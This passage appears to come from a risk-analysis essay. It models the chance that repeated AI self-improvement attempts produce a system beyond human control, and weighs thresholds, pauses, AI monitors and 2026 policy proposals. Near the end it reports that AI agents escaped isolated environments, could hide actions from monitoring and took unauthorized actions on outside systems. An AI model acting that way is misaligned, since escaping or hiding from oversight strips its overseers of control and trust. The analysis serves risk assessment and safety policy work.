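| | No testing | A test that catches every disabling error |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 39% | 0% |
| Capable, original goals | 37% | 61% |
| Capable, altered goals | 24% | 39% |

A perfect test of ability prevents every breakdown, but some of the systems it saves will have their goals altered. If the original goals were safe, the test raises the share of systems that are capable but may have unsafe goals from 24% to 39%. People may still be able to correct such a system or switch it off. But a developer who tests only for ability will see a reliable product in every case and have no reason to check its goals.

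## Capability thresholds and other obstacles that all attempts share

A bad rewrite ruins one system, but others can still try. A *shared obstacle*, such as a limit on how far any program can improve itself, would stop every attempt for the same reason. The formula for independent attempts does not account for this possibility.

### What a shared obstacle does to the total

Suppose there is a 50% chance that runaway self-improvement is impossible. If it is possible, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, whatever happens in the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

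0.5 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the total probability stays at or below 50% however many attempts are made. An analyst who overlooked the obstacle might work out that an attempt succeeds 2.5% of the time on average and put that figure into the formula for independent attempts.

| Attempts | Independent, 2.5% each | With the shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
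| 10 | 22% | 20% |
| 50 | 72% | 46% |
| 100 | 92% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The two columns hardly differ for the first ten attempts, so the mistake matters little in a short series, but in a long one it can nearly double the estimate. When all attempts share one unknown p, applying the formula to the average p always overestimates the chance of at least one success in a series.

A shared obstacle doesn't have to be absolute. If there is a 50% chance that one exists, and success is almost certain within a thousand attempts if it doesn't, then an obstacle that leaves each attempt a 0.01% chance instead of none gives a total chance of about 55% that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds. In principle the total approaches 100% with more attempts, but it takes about 7,000 to reach 75%.

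### What fifty failures show

A shared obstacle also makes failures informative. In the example above:

1. If runaway self-improvement is possible, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%.
2. If it is impossible, 50 failures are certain.
3. The two cases began equally likely, so after 50 failures the chance that it is possible is 7.7 ÷ (7.7 + 100), or about 7%.

After fifty failures, the estimated chance that the fifty-first attempt succeeds is about 0.36%, down from 2.5% for the first, even though nobody has made anything safer. Only the estimate of p has changed, because p is fixed in this example. Developers who learn from a failure may also change p itself.

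How far the estimate falls depends on what people believed at the start. Someone with no idea of p might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that n attempts all fail is then 1/(n + 1), and after n failures the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 50 failures that is 1.9%, about five times the figure above, and success is still certain in the long run. The two people have seen the same failures, but their estimates differ because the first thought p might be exactly zero and the second gave that possibility no weight.

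Fifty failures, like the ten harmless attempts in the earlier example, are weak evidence about a much more capable system. Suppose that, if runaway self-improvement is possible, today's systems have a 0.1% chance of achieving it per attempt and the next generation will have a 5% chance. Fifty failures by today's systems would then be 95% likely even if runaway self-improvement is possible. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that it is possible, the failures would lower that only to 49%. The first attempt by the next generation would have a 2.4% chance of success, compared with 2.5% if we ignored the failures. A developer who cites a long record of failures as reassurance therefore needs to show that the systems in it were capable enough to have succeeded.

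### An unknown threshold

There may be a *capability threshold*, a level of ability below which self-modification can't sustain further improvement. Suppose that ability runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. For simplicity, suppose also that every attempt at or above the threshold ends with the system beyond human control and every attempt below it fails. One attempt by a system at level 5 then has a 50% chance of success. A thousand attempts at level 5 still have only a 50% chance of producing any success, because if the first fails, the rest will too.

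If F(x) is the chance that the threshold is at or below x, the cumulative probability is

F(the highest level anyone has tried).

The total probability doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but each failure changes the odds for later ones. If an attempt at level 5 fails, the threshold must lie between 5 and 10, so another attempt at level 5 has no chance, while one at level 6 has a 20% chance. If that fails too, an attempt at level 7 has a 25% chance, then 33% at level 8 and 50% at level 9. As long as developers keep building more capable systems, each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. The figures rise this steeply because the example assumes that the threshold is certain to be within reach. If there is a 30% chance that no system can ever reach it, the total probability can't exceed 70%.

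Most real attempts would also involve luck. Suppose an attempt above the threshold succeeds only 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success at level 5 is then 10% with one attempt and 45% with ten, while at level 8 it is 16% with one attempt and 71% with ten. Repetition brings this chance closer to its maximum, the probability that the most capable system is above the threshold, which is 50% at level 5 and 80% at level 8.

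In this model, thousands of experiments like Conitzer's, in which an AI system trained a far weaker one, add nothing to the cumulative probability once a leading company has tried something stronger. But the threshold could move if computing gets cheaper or tools improve. A system at level 5 might then be able to do in 2030 what one couldn't do in 2026, and repeating a failed attempt would make sense.

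### Why early systems might fall short

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for a capability threshold in 2010. He wrote that the first systems with human-level general intelligence wouldn't massively increase that intelligence by modifying themselves, because "they won't be smart enough to do that". He compared an early system to a toddler, and said that everyone he knew who saw a real chance of such a system making itself vastly superhuman was associated with the Singularity Institute.

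People on LessWrong objected to the comparison. They argued that a program that matches a toddler by some measures might far exceed adults by others, such as coding ability, and that it would understand its own source code more easily than people understand their brains. The point about ability has held up well, since today's models write most of the code at companies where people still choose the research questions. The point about source code applies better to hand-written programs than to neural networks, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads a file.

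Goertzel's remark was only about the first systems. If he was right, early attempts are unlikely to succeed, but later ones still might. Early failures should therefore not reassure anyone, since he expected them.

Kruel's doubt would apply to later systems too. He asked how anyone knows that a mind at any level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, when many people can't handle the complexity of a worm's brain. A more intelligent system is presumably harder to understand, so it might be no closer to improving itself than a simpler one was. Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight. For an intelligence explosion to happen, each increase in brightness would have to extend the beam by more than the added distance to the next discovery, and he thought this an unreasonable assumption.

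But a system doesn't have to understand itself to improve. As one reader replied, evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved in much the same way. Another reader gave a firmer reason to doubt that self-improvement can continue. Circuit design and memory management involve problems with no known fast exact method, so a system redesigning its own hardware and software might soon need much more computation for each gain than for the last. The same reader acknowledged that the theory describes how the work grows as problems become very large, and that the problems that matter in practice may be small enough to solve.

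Kruel also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later reader pointed out that a program had since done so by playing against itself. Programs' failure to do something so far is weak evidence of an obstacle that all of them share.

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) called this threshold *universality*, a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Reaching it takes more than the ability to build an equal. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could presumably build another, but this might continue forever without any gain in intelligence.

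One argument against universality is that chimpanzees learn but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try. Individual people also stop well short of runaway improvement. Researchers had spent half a century trying to write programs that keep improving themselves, and every one stalled. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest. Many in the field concluded that the whole idea was a mistake, which they called the bootstrap fallacy. There is also a theoretical argument that a system must favour some explanations from the start to learn quickly, and the stronger that bias, the fewer things it can learn.

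On the other side, Hall noted that living cells reproduce themselves, so the fact that no factory can do so doesn't show that machines never could. Evolution, like Lenat's programs, searches and builds on what it finds, but it didn't stall at single-celled life. Hall was persuaded by the example of science. An individual scientist has limited memory, a short life and a fixed outlook, but the scientific community has no evident limit on what it can learn, because its members start with different biases and some of them turn out to be right. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

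Hall concluded that the average person may be just below universality, and that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined. If he was right, an attempt requires far more than one clever program, so there will be fewer attempts and each will be easier to notice.

Hall's argument depends on members who differ, so a company running thousands of copies of one model probably doesn't meet his requirement. The copies have the same weights, and so presumably much the same biases. Several companies' models working together would come closer. One of Hall's reasons for calm was his prediction that early human-level systems would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming turned out to be among the first skills that AI systems acquired.

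### Data, hardware and diminishing returns

Bostrom described the speed of self-improvement as the skilled effort put into improving a system divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asked what happens if resistance grows too. Suppose effort equals intelligence, I, and resistance is 1 + I/10. The system improves at a rate of 5 when its intelligence is 10 and about 9 when it is 100, and the rate never exceeds 10. Intelligence still grows without limit, but its growth becomes nearly linear.

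Benthall then looked for such resistance in prediction, which he took to be part of any intelligent task. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy is limited to that of a perfect calculation, and speed is limited by the hardware. He argued that a system can't improve its starting assumptions by reasoning, because they are by definition what it believed before it learned anything. Further improvement then requires better data or faster hardware, which have to come from outside the system.

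Benthall acknowledged that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. One gap is that he showed limits exist but not how far away they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so software alone had at least that much room to improve. Benthall's limits also constrain a system most when it works alone, whereas a developer that uses AI to build its next model can buy chips and collect data.

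In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argued that growth would slow even with outside help, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because spending and staff grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad thought AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problem gets harder no matter who is working on it.

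He also pointed to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Some steps in building AI, such as mining materials and constructing factories, are hard to speed up.

Thorstad denied that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines surpass people by several orders of magnitude. The cumulative-probability argument does not need a claim that strong, because an AI system might escape human control with much less than that. A tenfold limit on the speed of progress would not be very reassuring either, since it would allow a decade of progress in a year.

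One of Thorstad's reasons depends on the choice of scale. He cited evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have therefore improved linearly in rating but exponentially in their odds of winning, and neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Thorstad's point about harder ideas doesn't have this problem, because research effort is measured in dollars and hours.

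### Whether the next system would stall at the same point

Even if all these limits apply to one system, a later attempt could still succeed. A LessWrong user restating Yudkowsky's view supposed that the first self-improving system stalls slightly above human level, and asked why another wouldn't appear within months or years and go further. This is essentially the 2011 commenter's argument. It works if the first system stalled because of its own design, since a later developer can choose a different one.

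Another participant answered that resources would limit improvement. A system would stall for lack of computing power, robots or data, whichever was scarcest, and would improve only as the supply grew. The participant imagined laboratories the size of mountains, with power plants to match, and added that explosive processes in nature soon stop, as when bacteria run out of food or a nuclear bomb blows itself apart.

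The examples show that such growth ends, but a nuclear chain reaction can release enough energy to destroy a city before it stops. More importantly, the supply of resources isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it nearly 400 times larger in five years. If computing power sets the limit, two systems built in the same year will stall at about the same point, so a second attempt that year adds little risk. A system built five years later could go further. The total risk then depends mainly on how many years capacity keeps growing.

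Ord lists six levels at which an intelligence explosion might stop. They differ in how many attempts would share the limit.

| What sets the limit | Which attempts share it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems | All |
| The matter and energy available in one solar system | All, for a very long time |
| The type of hardware, such as silicon chips | All that use it |
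| The type of algorithm, such as neural networks | All that use it |
| Training data, which lack much of what people know but never write down | All that rely on similar data |
| The AI that started the process | That attempt and its descendants |

The limits at the top of the table are the firmest, but they probably lie far above the level of capability needed to escape human control. The limits lower down could stop a system much sooner, but a later developer might avoid them. An obstacle can keep the cumulative probability low forever only if it is permanent and stops systems before they can escape human control, and none of the arguments above shows that such an obstacle exists. There is better evidence for obstacles that last years, such as a shortage of computing power or a weakness common to all neural networks.

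### How strong the feedback was in 2026

The question for the near future is whether each improvement in AI now speeds up the next one enough to keep the process going. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, turned this into a condition they could test. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up through the work of AI systems alone, even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stop growing. It requires that

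return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

Each term is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The group took the first term to be about 1, because algorithms had become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort on them also tripled. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put the third term at about 6.5. On that scale, a one-point improvement in an AI system must raise research effort by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

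The 15% figure comes from working out the effect of tripling efficiency, which adds about seven points to the index. If each point increases research effort by about 15%, seven points nearly triple it, which is enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency in about the same time. If each point adds less, each tripling takes longer than the last unless people add more staff or computers.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the earlier one in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and the group thinks the staff's estimate was very likely too high.

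The group calls the calculation very rough. The 9% is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the requirement. The requirement is also uncertain. The group cites another estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three, which would lower the requirement to about 7% per point. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the group assumed, which would lower the return to research and raise the requirement. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the feedback was too weak on average up to mid-2026, but poor evidence of how close it was to the requirement.

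Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that step to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. AI would first help with whatever is easiest to check, so progress would jump and then stall until AI could help with the rest, a pattern the group calls a growth spurt. Research could also run short of computers for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, however, two of the group's members wrote that the evidence for such bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

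Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, included a further feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of other research automated, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation spread quickly enough.

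Nobody expects capability to become infinite in reality, and Ord shows that infinity is harder to reach than equations of this kind suggest. These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the *generation time*. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generations lasting two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit within four years, but generations lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not all fit within any fixed period, however large the gain from each.

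In practice, generation times probably can't shrink to zero. An AI system can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but developing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

Growth could still be very fast. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After 56 months, capability has doubled 12 times, and from then on it doubles every month. Ord stresses that the absence of a singularity doesn't make growth safe, and gives the example of AI research running at ten times its former speed.

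He also warns against reading too much into measurements like those of Cunningham and colleagues. Feedback can be weak over one range of capability and strong over a later one, or the reverse, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about feedback outside that range. He considers feedback above the required strength to be limited evidence for an explosion.

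Anthropic's reports from 2026 are consistent with feedback that is real but not yet strong. When Claude Mythos Preview improved much faster than the earlier trend, the company said that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If the pace of research is a fair measure of research effort, less than a doubling over 16 points is a gain of under 5% per point, which is further from the requirement than the staff's estimate.

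METR's later estimate is consistent with this. METR found that research at Anthropic had accelerated, and the part it attributed to AI would by itself make research about 1.8 times as fast. At the top of METR's range, though, AI would have more than doubled the pace.

Anthropic said in a report covered by The Decoder that it was unclear whether today's training methods could give AI systems research taste, the judgment to choose which questions are worth pursuing. If they can't, every developer that uses those methods will face the same obstacle. But Anthropic also said that most progress between major breakthroughs comes from incremental work, that Claude already does this work well, and that it could produce compounding acceleration even if people kept choosing the questions.

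The strength of the feedback is similar across attempts because the leading developers use similar methods and hardware. If the feedback is too weak at one company, it is probably too weak at its rivals, so six companies that fail to achieve runaway improvement in the same year provide little more evidence than one. This similarity could also make them all succeed at about the same time. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs. If that grows by 10% a year, it will be strong enough in a little over five years, and if it grows by 50% a year, in about fifteen months. In either case, several developers would overcome the obstacle at once, and a long run of earlier failures would have given no warning.

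## What could end the series of attempts

Even without a permanent obstacle, the series could end if people or AI systems made sure that nobody tried again. The 2011 commenter thought that some force would have to stop dangerous systems "every single time". One objection is that a single *permanent stop*, after which nobody makes another attempt, would be enough if it came before any attempt had succeeded.

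### The chance of success before a permanent stop

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and each failed attempt has a chance s of permanently ending the series. Let T be the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds.

1. The first attempt succeeds with probability p.
2. It fails and leads to a permanent stop with probability (1 − p) × s.
3. It fails and the series continues with probability (1 − p) × (1 − s). Everyone is then back at the starting point, so the chance of a later success is T again.
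4. Adding the two ways to reach a success gives T = p + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × T.

Solving for T gives

T = p / (p + s − ps).

With p at 1%, the total is 17% if s is 5%, and 50% if s is 1%.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | s = 0 | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

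The objection is therefore right that nobody has to stop every attempt, because any fixed s above zero keeps eventual success from being certain. But when p and s are both small, the total probability of success depends almost entirely on their ratio, so a tiny p is reassuring only if a permanent stop is much more likely than a success. To keep the total below 5%, s has to be at least about 19 times as large as p.

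A stop also ends the series only if it is permanent. Suppose 5% of failures lead to a ban, but only one ban in five is permanent. Then s, the chance that a failure ends the series for good, is 1%, and the cumulative probability is 50% instead of 17%.

Whatever ends the attempts has to stop every company. Suppose six companies each run a separate series, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of a failure that stops only that company (s). Each company then has a 17% chance of eventual success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If new companies keep joining, that chance approaches 100%.

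The value of s can also change from one failure to the next. If the first failure has a 10% chance of leading to a permanent stop, and that chance halves with each further failure because people get used to them, the cumulative probability with p at 1% is about 82%. Alarming failures could have the opposite effect. If one failure in ten does visible damage, and half of those lead to a permanent stop, s is 5% even if nobody reacts to the other nine.

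### What a pause changes

A pause delays the next attempt, but in this model it doesn't change the chance that the series ever produces a success, because p and s are probabilities per attempt, not per year. If p and s are both 1% and there is one attempt a year, the chance of a success within 20 years is 17%. If everyone pauses for five of those years, there is time for only 15 attempts and the chance falls to 13%, but the chance that the series ever produces a success is still 50%. The pause still has some value because it gives people five more years before either outcome.

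A pause helps more if people use the time to change p or s. In the same example, better safeguards that cut p to 0.5% would lower the total from 50% to 33%. If governments instead found a way to stop everyone after a bad failure, raising s to 5%, the total would fall to 17%. With both changes, it would be 9%. A pause can also help if people can agree to stop before a failure happens. If negotiators have a 2% chance of agreeing on a lasting ban in each year of a five-year pause, they have about a 10% chance overall, which lowers the total from 50% to 45%.

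In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thought a slower pace was worthwhile only if companies used the time for safeguards, such as better monitoring, better tests and research into what happens inside a model.

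A badly designed pause could raise p instead. If chip makers keep producing while developers wait, the next attempt will have far more computing power than the last. If only careful developers wait, a careless one may make the next attempt. If p doubled to 2%, the total in the example would rise from 50% to 67%.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that people can change p, the chance that an attempt leads to loss of control. But a careful company changes only its own p, and the total risk depends on everyone who makes attempts. Suppose four attempts in five come from careful developers, with a p of 0.1%, and the fifth comes from a careless developer, with a p of 1%. The average p is then 0.28%. If s, the chance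 that the series ends after any given attempt, is 1%, the total chance of loss of control is 22%, compared with 9% if everyone were careful.

### A first system that blocks the rest

If an attempt succeeds, the resulting system might prevent everyone from making further attempts, perhaps permanently. This would not lower the chance of at least one success, because one would already have occurred.

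A successful system that blocks later attempts could lower the chance of a disaster if it is benign. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p), something else has a 1% chance of ending the series after each attempt (s), and 30% of successes are benign. If the first success always blocks later attempts, the chance that a harmful system ever gets free is 35%. If a benign system leaves other developers alone, the series continues and the chance rises to 41%. The difference is small because something else usually ends the series before a benign system can.

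A benign system might also arrive too late to block anyone. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a commenter considered a world with a trillion AI systems, only one of them Friendly, and expected either a war or a compromise in which people might get a trillionth of the available matter.

Some developers would refuse even a benign AI takeover. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they reason that even an AI with exactly the right values could escape control if it were too far beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up control of humanity.

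A system that its owners still control might also be able to block everyone else's attempts. The attempt that produced it would be a failure by the definition used here, so the series would end permanently without a success. One participant in the 2011 thread imagined something similar, a superintelligence that an American intelligence agency keeps "chained up in their basement". But the owners would have to be willing to use it against every other developer, including foreign governments, and they could never lose control of it. The risk would then accumulate over the years from one system instead of over a series of systems. If the owners had a 1% chance of losing control each year, they would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century.

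### Other AIs as guards

Instead of one dominant system, many AI systems might watch for any that tried to break free. The 2011 commenter thought that fast-thinking emulations of human minds might do this, but listed several things that would also have to be true:

1. Effective self-modification requires vast resources.
2. Working out a plan against humanity requires even more. Otherwise the guards could discover the plan before it started only by chance, because a more intelligent system would have allowed for what they were going to do.
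3. No biological human whom the system can reach and fool has the power to bring about our destruction.

The first two conditions would give the guards time. The third depends on how easily people are fooled, which faster guards would not change. Even if all three conditions were met, the guards would have to keep working for as long as anyone makes attempts.

Guards lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they don't end the series. If they catch 95% of the systems that would otherwise succeed, p falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts falls from 63% to 5%. Over 10,000 attempts, though, that chance is still 99% with the guards. Guards help much more in the long run if each attempt also carries even a modest chance, s, of a permanent stop. If s is 1%, the same guards cut the chance that any attempt ever succeeds from 50% to 5%.

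Companies already use AI to monitor AI, with mixed results. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. In OpenAI's own tests, agents found ways out of their isolated environments and onto the internet, but the company said it found none that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is evidence that guards can catch today's agents. The commenter's second condition concerns whether they could catch a much more capable system.

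The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a version of the idea that doesn't need emulations. As the blogger thezvi describes it in *Being Against Handoverism*, people would use AI to monitor and control AI, and keep systems with safe goals more capable than those without. The safe systems would then keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path won't achieve this. He thinks it would first require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

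### Worldwide monitoring and bans

Kruel thought a theory of Friendly AI would not help against some of the risks he took seriously, since someone who writes an intelligent computer virus, for example, doesn't want it to be friendly. He proposed political and security measures instead, including a "global immune system" to keep anyone from getting ahead of everyone else. The first intelligent surveillance systems would have to be open and democratic, so that everyone could watch for danger.

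If it worked, such a system would cover everyone and might last indefinitely. The objection in the thread was political, with one reply calling it the "Roboto Protocol" and saying that nobody had ever seen politics produce the kind of results it would need.

Governments would be both the enforcers and the hardest developers to monitor. Another participant pointed out that nation-states have large research resources and can keep secrets better than companies. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and the participant thought four years would be a very long time for human-level AI to drive an intelligence explosion. The participant also cited Hanson's view that governments were too stupid to notice such technology early and understand what it would do. That view now looks wrong. In September 2026 the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China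 for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay, but a hotline doesn't stop anyone from making further attempts.

Imperfect monitoring can still reduce the total probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If 100 planned attempts each have a 1% chance of success, preventing 95 of them lowers the total from 63% to 5%. But the remaining five would probably be secret projects with few outside checks. If each of those had a 5% chance instead, the total would be 23%.

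Chalmers thought it entirely possible that people would use legal, financial and military means to prevent the development of AI at or above human level, but he doubted they could do so indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try, they agreed it wouldn't, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed such AI first.

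That is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that stops both sides. Each side would have to be able to check such an agreement, though, and Amodei warned in September that any deal with an authoritarian government must address the risk of secret violations. His November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely.

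Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. A country that slows down alone can do so without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

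Even Lifland's preferred agreement would be temporary, preventing the development of dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. If it lasted that long, it could work as well as a permanent stop, because attempts would resume with a much lower p. If it collapsed after ten years with the problem still unsolved, attempts would resume with more computing power.

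### Policy thresholds

The limits in force in 2026 are narrower. Some companies set *policy thresholds*, levels of capability at which they must meet certain conditions before going further. A developer that meets the conditions may continue, so a policy threshold isn't designed as a permanent stop. It is meant to lower p, and only for the developers it binds.

OpenAI reached one of these points in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI slowed its work and strengthened its safeguards, then launched the model in early September.

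A company can also rewrite its thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The commitment to pause therefore doesn't apply when competitors are close, which is also when developers have the most reason to hurry. Because a company can withdraw such a pledge, the pledge is weak evidence for a high s.

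By November, leaders at both companies wanted thresholds that would bind their rivals. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). OpenAI computes it on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

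A limit on perplexity would be hard to enforce. Companies test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable, and outsiders can't check a score computed on private code. Training after the first stage can also make a model more capable without changing its measured perplexity, so a company could reach a dangerous level of capability while staying within the limit. Pachocki accepts that developers would need to combine several measures.

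Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to Diario TI, the proposal gives governments no particular role and doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants shared standards because a company that slows down alone can't tell whether others are doing the same. The proposal doesn't solve that problem without anyone to verify compliance.

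Amodei's outline for legislation, published the same day, would let the government block a frontier model's public release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The power over training and internal use matters more here, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.

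The outline also includes a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. This would be an American law, though, and it is only a proposal for now.

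Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland's model suggests how much each measure would delay progress. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

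The figures for the longer wait assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, considers a 14-day wait almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, but he wants the driver to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway improvement from dangerous capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

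A 12-week wait does not by itself change anything in the formula. It helps directly only if evaluators can find a dangerous flaw before it ends, but it could also break up a continuous programme. At the end of each wait, somebody would have to decide whether the new model may help build the next one, and a regulator with the power to extend the wait could refuse. That could raise s, although a 14-day wait that the company imposes on itself gives no outsider the power to refuse.

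### What failures led to in 2026

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about whether failures stop further attempts. In several incidents, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions on outside computer systems. These were not attempts at self-modification and were closer to escapes. But they were public failures of control at leading companies, so the responses give some idea of what a failed attempt at self-modification might lead to.

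| When work stopped | Company | What stopped | What happened next |
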